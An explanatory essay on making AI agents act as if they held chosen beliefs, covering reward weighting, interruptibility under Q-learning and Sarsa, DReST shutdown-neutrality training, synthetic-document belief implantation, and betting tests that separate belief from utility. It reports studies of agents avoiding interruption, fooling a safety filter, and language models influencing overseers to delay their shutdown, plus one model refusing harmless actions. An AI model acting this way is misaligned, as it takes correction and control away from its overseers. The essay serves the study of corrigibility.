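Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a further problem, explained in the Arbital article, with balancing terms that the agent recalculates as its prospects change. If the agent's present utility function doesn't allow for the recalculation, the agent will disagree with its future self about what to do. If the utility function does allow for it, the agent will stop caring how well it can shut down, as the crane agent did, and may remove its shutdown function.

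In 2010, Armstrong expected that an AI with a balanced utility function would replace it only with another balanced one, unless something made balance a disadvantage, such as another agent that had sworn to blow up any AI with a balanced utility. He warned that this wasn't guaranteed. An AI could also keep the balance but place more value on defecting in worlds where the balanced event never happens.

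## Reward weights and implanted beliefs in trained systems

The proofs so far concern agents that maximise expected utility exactly. Engineers instead let a neural network act, reward it, and adjust its parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely. No separate part of the network holds a utility function, so they can't write a weight of 100 into one. They can only multiply the rewards the network gets in training and see what it learns.

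### One useful claim in a hundred

Suppose the claims agent is a network that learns by a policy gradient method, which makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Its designers use effective disbelief with a constant of zero, so only audited claims earn a reward. In the simplest version of the method, a reward of zero leaves the network unchanged, so if auditors open 1% of claims, the agent learns nothing from the other 99%. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 claims include no audit, and it takes 299 claims to have a 95% chance of at least one.

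A constant of 5 would make learning even harder. After every unaudited claim, the agent would become more likely to repeat what it had just done, whether it had read the receipts or skimmed them. These changes would cancel out on average, as the theorem would suggest, but they would add noise during learning.

The agent learns the wrong behaviour from unaudited claims, because skimming one earns 2 points more than reading it. Skimming an audited claim earns 8 points less than reading it, and a weight of 100 raises that loss to 800, so a single audit outweighs 399 unaudited claims. Until the first audit, however, everything the agent learns favours skimming.

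The designers could teach nearly the same lesson by auditing half the claims in training and leaving the rewards alone, since a weight of 100 makes the agent act as if the chance of an audit were about 50%. With weighted rewards and a 1% audit rate, the agent would need about 64 times as many claims to judge the average difference between reading and skimming equally well, even if it could see how the two compared on every claim. That means 6,400 claims and 64 audits instead of 100 claims and 50 audits. Weighting therefore doesn't save the auditors any work during training, but it lets the agent learn from ordinary work at the true audit rate.

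The unaudited claims can still be useful to a system that learns both to predict and to earn rewards. For example, Holtman's planner could use all 6,400 claims to improve its model of the office.

### Whether weights last in a neural network

Even with plenty of data, a weight can lose its effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They multiplied the errors on one animal by a weight, so that those errors counted for more than errors on the other, at ratios of up to 256 to 1 in either direction.

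Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs, but Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation after 1,000 passes through the data. They compared 17 weightings, taking a majority vote over nine networks for each, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed about a given test photograph. Agreement was 78% among networks that had the same weighting and differed only in their random starting point.

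The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, but only after more than 100 passes through the training data. People usually train that model for three or four passes, so the weighting may still have an effect when they stop.

A weight settles conflicts between examples, and these networks had none left to settle. They were large enough to label every training photograph correctly, so they didn't have to accept mistakes about cats to avoid mistakes about dogs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a mathematical explanation of the fading. Its main idea shows up in a simple case. Let *z* be the margin by which a network favours the right label, and suppose its error on an example is e⁻ᶻ, which is close to how the usual measures of error behave once *z* is large. A weight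 of *k* on the example gives

*k* e⁻ᶻ = e^−(*z* − log *k*)

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by log *k*. For a weight of 256, that is about 5.5. But training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less as they grow.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reaches a similar result for linearised networks, a simplified mathematical model of real ones. If weighted training reduces the training error below a small number ε, the network's predictions differ from those produced by unweighted training by at most a constant times √ε.

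Whether a weight keeps its effect depends on the error measure. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the exponential with a measure that falls more slowly, such as 1/*z*, where *z* is the margin. A weight of *k* then makes the error *k*/*z*, which is the unweighted error at a margin of *z*/*k*. Dividing by *k* shrinks large and small margins by the same proportion, so the weight keeps its effect. In tests on images, this improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted measure.

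However, the weights that worked best in Wang and colleagues' theory were much larger than the imbalance between the classes. If one class had ten times as many examples as the other, the natural correction would be a weight of 10 on the rarer class, but they proved their result for weights of around 10³, or 1,000. Designers who calculate a weight from the as-if probability they want therefore can't assume that training with it will make a network act on that probability.

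Byrd and Lipton found that some common training settings, such as L2 regularisation, also restored part of the weights' effect. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which stops the margins from growing indefinitely. But the strength of the effect then depends on the size of the penalty, and they saw no principled way to choose that size. Deleting some of the examples of one animal, by contrast, clearly changed what the networks did.

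The claims agent differs from these classifiers because audited and unaudited claims call for different behaviour, and it can't tell them apart. If every claim is new, even a huge network can't satisfy both cases, so the weight still affects what the agent does. The weight could lose that effect if the designers train the agent repeatedly on a stored set of claims, because a large network could memorise which ones went unaudited and learn to skim only those. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by giving 5% of their photographs the wrong label. No general rule could then get every label right, but the networks could still fit them all, and the weights again had surprisingly little effect.

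Effective disbelief should be less prone to this problem than a large finite weight. Giving a claim a weight of zero is the same as deleting it, because the claim then contributes nothing however long training lasts.

Weights can also keep their effect when a network is far from fitting its data perfectly. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the relative weight on errors in mathematics, with the training text unchanged, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. Its score on a test of general knowledge also rose slightly. A model of this size can't predict every word of its training text, so it always has to trade errors on some words against errors on others, and the weights affect that trade-off.

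Li and colleagues also explain that giving a kind of text more weight and including more of it can have the same average effect on the next update, but including more gives a less noisy estimate of what that update should be. The two audit schemes differ in the same way. These experiments weighted prediction errors, though, and a reward for an action is a noisier signal than the correct next word.

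### Learning rules that contain an as-if belief

Designers can sometimes make an agent act on a belief it does not hold by choosing its learning rule, without changing any rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 for delivering a box through the loading bay and 7 for taking a longer route. On half of its trips through the bay, a supervisor takes over the controls and turns it back, so it earns nothing. The designers don't want the robot to learn to avoid the bay, because that would mean learning to avoid supervision.

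If the robot judges each route by what it earned there, it values the bay at 5 and goes the long way round. A robot that learns by Q-learning goes through the bay. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. In the bay, the best action is to drive straight on, which is worth 10. The supervisor often replaces this action with another, but that doesn't lower the estimate of what driving straight on is worth. Ignoring the small effect of γ, the robot therefore values entering the bay at 10.

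A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action instead of the best one. If the next action means the one the robot actually carries out, the estimate for entering the bay is the average of 10 and 0, and the robot avoids the bay.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. They showed that Q-learning ignores such interruptions, whereas Sarsa adapts to them unless modified. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any rule for changing an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its policy first. They distinguished two ways an agent might adapt. It could avoid situations where someone will override it, or choose an action that doesn't trigger the override.

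| What the agent learns from | Example | Avoids situations with overrides | Avoids triggering an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Next action its policy selects | One version of Sarsa | No | No |
| Next action it carries out | Another version of Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and favour those that earn more reward, so they pick up any behaviour that increases it. The equations that Q-learning solves include the rewards and the effects of each action, but not the chance that somebody overrides an action by replacing it with another. Their solution is therefore the best policy for a world without overrides.

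The version of Sarsa in the third row ignores overrides even though it learns about its own policy. This corrects an earlier suggestion by Leike and colleagues that Q-learning ignores overrides because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one it is following. Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms, and the results agreed with the theory. Their convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for every situation and action, which a neural network doesn't do.

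An agent that ignores overrides behaves as if it believed they never happen, which can be a disadvantage. If grit in the loading bay sometimes jammed the robot's wheels, a robot trained with Q-learning would ignore the jams as it ignores the supervisor's interventions, and would keep driving into the grit. But an agent that adapts to overrides can defeat its safeguards. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

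Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that this approach doesn't work with policy gradient methods, which researchers often use to train language models. When Leike and colleagues tested whether agents would let people interrupt them, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed interruptions, while A2C, which uses policy gradients, learned to prevent them. Even Q-learning only ensures that the agent never earns a reward in training for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still avoid shutdown in a new situation.

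### Rewarding an agent for varying when it shuts down

Thornley and colleagues developed a reward that works with policy gradients. They want an agent that cares how well it does in the time it has, but not how long that time is. They use "preference" to mean only a pattern of choice. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent should therefore choose at random between an early and a late shutdown, then do as well as it can before the shutdown it has chosen.

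Their reward is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent goes through the same small task many times. On attempt number *i*, its reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.9, and *k* is the number of trajectory lengths available. *N* is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, and *m* is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short trajectory worth as much as a perfect long one.

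Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. On the eleventh attempt, a perfect performance would earn 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, at the long length and 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69, at the short one. The agent can't exploit this by alternating, because all the attempts look the same to it and it doesn't remember earlier ones, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over 64 perfect attempts, always choosing the same length earns about 19, while choosing at random with equal probability earns about 67 on average. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward chooses the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as it can in each.

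They tested DReST on agents that moved around a small grid collecting coins. The agent shut down after four steps unless it pressed a button that gave it four more. The most valuable coin was only within reach if it pressed the button. The researchers measured neutrality as

−Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

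The DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.9945 and an average usefulness of 0.900. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, and averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. Designers of more complicated systems won't know *m* exactly, so the researchers also left *m* out and made one length more valuable than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 still chooses its less favoured length about 11% of the time.

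### From random choices to fixed probabilities

The researchers' real aim is an agent that doesn't pay to change when it will be shut down. Outside a grid, an agent can rarely choose the time of its shutdown directly, but it can often make an early one less likely. Thornley has proved that, under further conditions, an agent without preferences between different lengths will compare two uncertain options X and Y by the sums

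Σ u(X | *l*) and Σ u(Y | *l*)

where u(X | *l*) is the utility it expects from X if its trajectory has length *l*. The probability of each length doesn't appear. The agent therefore acts as if it can't affect when it will be shut down, even if it knows that it can.

The argument partly assumes that if a competent agent chooses at random between lengths when neither requires a sacrifice, it should not sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, someone who is happy to let a coin decide between two options would be foolish to pay for a biased coin.

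Taken literally, the sums above have the same weakness as Armstrong's fixed-odds agent. Suppose again that an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and that survival is worth 1. If the time of shutdown has nothing to do with the asteroid, survival has an expected value of 0.01 given an early shutdown and 0.01 given a late one, a total of 0.02. If the agent arranges to shut down early if and only if the asteroid hits, the expected values are 0 given an early shutdown and 1 given a late one, a total of 1. The agent would go to some trouble to arrange this, even though doing so wouldn't change the asteroid's path.

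Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used DReST to train neural networks with two policy gradient methods, PPO and A2C. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. On the new grids, the DReST agents scored 0.747 for neutrality with PPO and 0.769 with A2C, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.742 with both methods, compared with 0.667 for ordinary PPO agents and 0.635 for ordinary A2C agents. The researchers suggest that random choices stopped the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

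They also finetuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, then gave it a chance to influence a human overseer so that it would keep running longer. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% after training with an ordinary reward.

For a newer version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the researchers finetuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Both learned to choose the best short option and the best long one almost equally often. The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a new kind, in which they could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

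Suppose a model scores 10 if it shuts down early and 100 if it shuts down late, and each is equally likely. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%, but doing so lowers the scores to 9 and 95. Its expected score would still rise from 55 to 86.4, so an ordinary maximiser would raise the chance. An agent that takes the probabilities as fixed would not, because it would score lower in both cases.

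| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The models had never trained on prompts like these, so the result is some evidence that random choice in simple cases leads to the more general attitude. DReST did more than make the models more random, since more randomness would have moved Qwen's 0.620 towards 0.5, not well below it.

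The first row matters more for safety than the second if a model picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, as language models usually do. An agent with a 30% chance of paying on each of ten independent occasions has a 97% chance of paying at least once.

Further tests showed that the two models had learned different things. Qwen was close to indifferent when a later shutdown had no downside, and it favoured delaying shutdown when that option also gave better scores at every length. Llama remained reluctant to delay shutdown in both cases. It seems to have learned to avoid influencing its shutdown at all, which is safer in some ways but would make it refuse harmless, useful actions that happened to keep it running.

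### Changing the belief instead

The alternative to all these methods is to change what the system believes. In training, the simplest way is to change how often an event happens. For example, if auditors audit every claim during training, the agent learns in an environment where an audit is certain.

For a network that learns only from rewards, implanting a belief can be exactly the same training as effective disbelief. If unaudited claims earn a constant reward of zero and the designers use the simplest policy gradient method, those claims leave the network unchanged, so training it only on the audited claims would produce the same network. The network could not learn from its rewards that the true audit rate is 1%. It would have to learn the rate in some other way, such as from text or from practice at predicting audits. Armstrong's reweighted agent has accurate beliefs by definition,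 but designers who train one have to provide those beliefs separately.

Language models learn most of their facts from text, so researchers can try to change a model's beliefs by training it on more text. In synthetic-document finetuning, a language model writes many articles, reports and other documents that all take a false statement for granted. The researchers then train another model on them. To make a model believe in universal audits, they might generate company handbooks, news stories about auditors, and memos that mention last week's audits in passing.

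*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) examined how deeply models believe facts implanted in this way. It tested whether a model used the false fact when reasoning about related questions, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembled those of true ones. Synthetic documents often produced beliefs that behaved like genuine knowledge, while stating the fact in a prompt or editing the model's parameters directly did not. But false facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were brittle, and the model represented them differently from true ones.

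This suggests that some conditions would be easier to implant than others. A company that audits every expense claim is unusual but contradicts nothing fundamental. It would probably be harder to convince a model that nobody ever reads its answers, since almost everything it knows about chatbots implies that people do.

The success of such training also qualifies Armstrong's argument that false beliefs are unstable. He assumed an agent that keeps learning from experience, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once people start using it, so it may handle a million unaudited claims without learning anything from them. The belief then only has to withstand the evidence in a single conversation, unless the model has a record of earlier ones or its developers train it again on what happened.

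Even a stable false belief can cause other errors. Thornley and colleagues warn that making an agent believe shutdown is impossible could lead to further false beliefs that make the agent less capable. A model that falsely believes that audits are universal might tell the finance department that it needs a hundred times as many auditors. A reweighted model with accurate beliefs would have no reason to make that mistake, provided its reward for giving advice didn't depend on an audit.

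The experiments on DReST measure what models choose, and those on synthetic documents mostly measure what models believe, so their results can't show which route works better. A direct comparison could use two copies of the same language model. Researchers would train one on documents saying that every claim is audited. They would tell the other the true rate and reward it only for the 1% of claims that an auditor opened. Both would then handle new claims, first without further information and then after reading an accurate log of ten audits in the last thousand claims. If the first model trusted the log, it would have a reason to start skimming claims. The log shouldn't change what the second model does, because it already knows the rate and still can't tell which claims an auditor will open.

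## How to tell that an agent has been modified

Suppose an inspector examines a claims agent without a record of its training. The agent reads receipts that an ordinary agent would skim. A series of bets can show whether it acts on an unusual probability of an audit. It is harder to tell whether the agent believes that probability or only acts as if it did.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the agent as a source of information. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a hypothetical political expert who expects a candidate to win an election. She thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she doesn't care about any payoff she would receive if he won. She will bet against him at any odds, and a visitor who copied her bets would probably lose. Nobody modified her, but she bets just like an agent with effective disbelief in his victory.

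### Finding the weight from bets

The inspector can offer the agent a bet that pays 1 if an auditor opens a claim and costs L if nobody does, in units of the agent's original utility. If the agent puts the probability of an audit at *p* and has a weight of *k* on audited worlds, it accepts as long as *kp* is greater than (1 − *p*)L. The largest loss it will risk is therefore

L = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

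which equals its as-if odds of an audit. The inspector raises L until the agent refuses, then divides that figure by the true odds to get *k*. If the chance of an audit is 1%, an ordinary agent refuses once L passes 0.0101, and an agent with a weight of 100 refuses once L passes 1.01.

The "true odds" are the odds given everything the agent has seen, so the inspector has to know what the agent has seen. The table shows the largest loss that each of three agents will risk to win 1. The fixed-odds agent always acts on even odds.

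| What the agent knows about the claim | True odds of an audit | Ordinary agent | Weight of 100 | Fixed-odds agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrived late | 1 to 11 | 0.091 | 9.09 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 | 1.01 | 1 |
| It arrived on time | 1 to 891 | 0.0011 | 0.112 | 1 |

An inspector who didn't realise that a claim had arrived late would divide 9.09 by 1/99 and get a weight of 900. Repeating the bet with different clues guards against this mistake, because a weight multiplies the ordinary agent's limit by the same number in every row, whereas the fixed-odds agent's limit is the same in every row.

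An agent whose utility is constant in worlds where nobody opens the claim will risk any amount on a bet that someone will open it, because losing the bet doesn't lower its utility. No list of bets can prove that an agent is like this, since one that risks a million to win 1 might have a weight of 100 million. A better test is to offer a free gift that arrives only if nobody opens the claim. An agent with constant utility is indifferent to the gift and may refuse it, and a refusal shows that the agent's weight is not finite, because an agent with a finite weight always accepts.

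An unmodified agent can also have an odd limit. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a flood at 1%, and will have $200,000 in a dry year and $100,000 after a flood. If doubling the homeowner's wealth halves what an extra dollar is worth to them, a dollar is worth twice as much after a flood, so they will make small bets at odds of 2 to 99, as if the chance of a flood were about 2%. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that the shape of a person's utility function makes no practical difference if the stakes are small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, found that the person's fortune apart from the bets must also be independent of the event. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, likewise found that small bets reveal probabilities distorted by what an extra dollar is worth in each case.

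Using smaller stakes doesn't help an inspector detect a reweighted agent, because a weight of 100 multiplies small rewards by the same factor as large ones. But if the inspector also has the original agent, it can serve as a control. Both agents have seen the same evidence, so if they also have the same other stakes in an audit, dividing one agent's limit by the other's gives 100, even when the inspector doesn't know the true odds. The inspector then knows that something multiplies the odds by 100, but not whether it is the agent's beliefs or its utilities.

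### Four agents that make the same bets

Each agent in the next table will risk up to 1.01 to win 1 if there is an audit. They also make the same choices about everything else, provided they can't influence the audits.

| Odds of an audit the agent believes | As a probability | Weight on audited worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 to 99 | 9% | 10 |
| 100 to 99 | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 to 99 | 91% | 0.1 |

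Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. Let μ(*s*) be the agent's real probability for state *s*, and u(*s*) the utility of some result there. Choose any other probabilities μ′(*s*) that rule nothing out. An agent with those probabilities and the utilities

μ(*s*) u(*s*) / μ′(*s*)

makes exactly the same choices, because the probability cancels when the agent multiplies the two. This is the scaling argument from *Utility vs Probability* in reverse, and economists call it the identification problem.

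Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered. Suppose she thinks he has a one in three chance of recovering, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if he did. Her odds are 1 to 2, and the extra value of money doubles them to 1 to 1, so she bets as if he had a one in two chance.

The usual solution is to assume that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens, and to call the resulting probability their belief. This would give 50% for both the woman and the agent that has a weight of 100 and believes an audit is 1% likely. Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on this assumption. Savage agreed that it was serious but replied, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

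Savage's theory does include a check that detects some people whose utilities depend on what happens. It requires their bets to imply the same answer about which of two events is more likely, whatever the prize. Baccelli describes a Mr Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and he thinks the two results equally likely. A payment of *x* would be worth *x* to him if she lived but only √*x* if she died, because he would become more cautious.

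Mr Smith can win a prize by betting either on his wife's death or on an event that has a 10% chance and happens only if she lives. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the 10% event, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, while betting on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because that bet is now worth 1.5 and the other 0.9. The two choices imply opposite rankings of which event is more likely, so an observer can tell that something other than belief is affecting them.

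A reweighted agent passes this check if its weights are positive. If a payment were worth 100*x* to Mr Smith when his wife lived and *x* when she died, he would rank the two events in the same misleading order for every prize. The check would detect negative weights. In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would renounce worldly goods if his wife died and would then prefer to have less money, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

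### Rotating probability into utility

Jeffrey-Bolker rotation is another way to trade probability against utility, besides using a weight. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes it under that name in the post *Probability is real and value is complex* and credits it to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker.

We can draw each event as an arrow from the same starting point. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, P, and its height is Q = P × V, where V is the agent's expected utility if the event happens. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. An arrow's slope is Q/P = V, so the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes every P and Q, but the steepest arrow stays the steepest as long as none swings past the vertical.

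In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two worlds they are in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left one to a swamp. The table shows what a rotation of 30 degrees does, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%.

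| | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, the left path has an expected utility of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards the expected utilities are 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller now has very strange beliefs about being in Left World, giving it a 25% chance after taking the left path and a 69% chance after taking the right one, as though choosing a path could affect which world they were already in. More extreme payoffs in Left World offset these beliefs, so the left path still has the higher expected utility.

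Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation." Some readers disagreed. One preferred Jaynes's approach, which derives probabilities from consistency conditions on belief and brings in utilities later. Another pointed out that probability has a special role in learning and reasoning, whatever its role in decisions. The rotation isn't possible if the agent's utilities are unlimited in both directions, because any rotation would then swing some arrow past the vertical.

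Demski's framework also assumes that an agent has preferences between any two events, including ones it can't control, which Demski admits "might be a little absurd". But an inspector could use these preferences to tell a reweighted agent from a belief-altered one. Suppose an agent reads every receipt, and doing so has a utility of 8 whether or not there is an audit. If its designers changed only its beliefs, news of an audit and news of no audit are each worth 8 to it. If they instead put a weight of 100 on audited worlds, news of an audit is worth 800 and news of no audit is still worth 8.

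An agent's preference between two pieces of news affects its choices only if it can influence which one is true. Economists have used this to identify beliefs, in what Tsakas calls the moral hazard approach. In the claims office, an action that raised the chance of an audit from 1% to 2% would gain the reweighted agent 0.01 × 792 = 7.92 points and the belief-altered agent nothing. But the test would miss reweighting if the designers had added a balancing constant, and it would wrongly flag an agent that simply liked auditors as reweighted. Baccelli (2019) writes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that most of the literature considers the identification problem solvable only when the agent can influence the event, but argues that this view is too pessimistic.

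### Paying for a forecast

Paying the agent under a proper scoring rule doesn't reveal its belief if the weight applies to the payment, as with the forecast of the fair coin. Suppose the agent announces a probability *q* and then loses (1 − *q*)² if an auditor opens the claim and *q*² if nobody does. An ordinary agent that believes the chance is 1% keeps its expected loss lowest by announcing 1%. If a weight of 100 applies to the penalty too, the expected loss is

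0.01 × 100 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.99 × *q*²

which is lowest when *q* is 1/1.99, or about 50%.

| Announced chance of an audit | Expected loss, ordinary agent | Expected loss, weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.980 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.498 |
| 99% | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The scoring rule has revealed the as-if probability. An agent with constant utility in the unaudited worlds would announce 100%.

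An inspector who suspected a weight of 100 could try to cancel it by making the penalties 100 times as large when nobody opens the claim. The reweighted agent would then announce its real belief of 1%. But a belief-altered agent that believed the chance was 50% would also announce 1%, because the larger penalties would lower its announcement by the same factor.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Robert Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three ways to obtain an expert's probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. All three work if the expert's utility is proportional to money. If it isn't, a lottery still works as long as the expert has no other stake in the event, while the other two methods also need the payments to shrink towards zero. If the expert does have another stake, all three can give the wrong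 probability. A weighted agent gives the wrong probability even if its utility is proportional to money in every world, because the proportion depends on whether the event happens.

If the designers leave the reward for forecasts unweighted, the reweighted agent announces a probability of 1% and the belief-altered agent announces 50%. An outside inspector can't create an unweighted reward by offering payments, because the agent values everything through its utility function, which includes the weight.

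### Asking about choices the agent does not face

An agent's bets can be used to separate its beliefs from its utilities if the agent also says how it would bet if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) presents a theory of this kind, which combines a person's actual preferences with their preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities.

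The inspector could ask the claims agent to suppose that exactly half of all claims will be audited, and to state the most it would then risk to win 1. A reweighted agent would answer 100, because the supposed odds are even but its rewards are still weighted. A belief-altered agent would answer 1. Without the supposition, both would risk up to 1.01. Dividing this real limit by the hypothetical one gives each agent's actual belief, which is odds of 1 to 99 for the reweighted agent and about even odds for the belief-altered agent.

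The agent must put its own opinion aside to answer. If the company actually started auditing half of all claims, we could no longer tell the two agents apart by their bets. An agent whose designers had multiplied the probability of every audited world by 100 would apply that factor to the new rate and would also risk 100.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) shows that the 1983 theory depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a single answer, although a related theory by Karni and Schmeidler does. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane instead let people compare lotteries in different states. For example, the inspector could ask whether the agent would rather win 1 in a world with an audit or 50 in a world without one. The reweighted agent would take the 1. All these methods rely on answers about imaginary choices,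 and Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond what people actually choose.

Tsakas tries to use only real choices by adding a second uncertain event, called a proxy. In the example of the paralysed husband, the husband is in a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got. So if a bet on whether he got the drug counts only if he recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, and her bets reveal her real probabilities. The same is true of bets that count only if he stays paralysed.

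Suppose these bets show that she thinks he probably got the drug if he recovers, with a probability of 2/3, and gives it only 1/3 if he doesn't. Let *r* be her overall probability of recovery. The two cases have to average out to the 50% she started with:

(2/3) *r* + (1/3)(1 − *r*) = 1/2

This gives *r* = 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives her a 2/3 chance of recovery with the drug and 1/3 with the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial.

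The inspector could do the same with a coin. Suppose the company tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight, and audits 2% of claims if it lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. In bets on the coin that count only if there is an audit, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3. In bets that count only if there isn't one, it gives heads 49.7%. If the agent believes the coin is fair, the same calculation gives the correct overall audit probability, 1.5%, even if the agent has a weight of 100.

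This test relies heavily on the assumption that the agent believes the coin is fair. If the inspector doesn't assume this and instead asks the agent to bet on the coin unconditionally, the reweighted agent bets as if heads had a 60% chance, because audits are more common with heads. Putting 60% into the calculation gives an audit probability of 60% as well, which is the as-if probability. A belief-altered agent whose designers had multiplied the probability of every audited world by 100 would make all the same bets, but it would actually believe that heads was 60% likely. Tsakas compares the proxy to the instrumental variables of statistics, which replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. Here, it is easier to defend the assumption that the agent believes a fair coin is fair than the assumption that it values audited and unaudited worlds equally, but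 an inspector who suspects someone of tampering with the agent's beliefs can't be sure that it believes the coin is fair.

### Evidence that wears down a belief

A commenter on Demski's post *Policy Alignment* suggested another difference: probabilities change in response to new information, while ideal utility functions don't. The inspector could therefore give the agent an accurate log of 1,000 past claims, ten of which were audited. If its designers had made it consider every audit rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the log would lower its estimate of the rate from 50% to about 1.1%, and the largest loss it would risk from 1 to about 0.011. An agent that already knew the rate and gave audited worlds a weight of 100 would still risk 1.01.

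But whether the limit falls depends on which fact the designers attached the factor to, as the example of the coin's bias and its next toss showed. It falls if they attached the factor to the audit rate and stays steady if they attached it to individual audits. Either result could come from a change in belief or in utility. We could use the log to identify the crudest kind of false belief, that most claims get audited, which is also the kind that designers are most likely to give a language model by training it on documents.

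### Stated beliefs and actions in language models

The inspector can also ask a language model how likely an audit is. An ideal agent would choose its answer to maximise its weighted utility, but a language model has learned to answer questions mostly from text, and a weight on its reward for handling claims might not change those answers. The model would then read the receipts even though it says that the chance of an audit is 1%.

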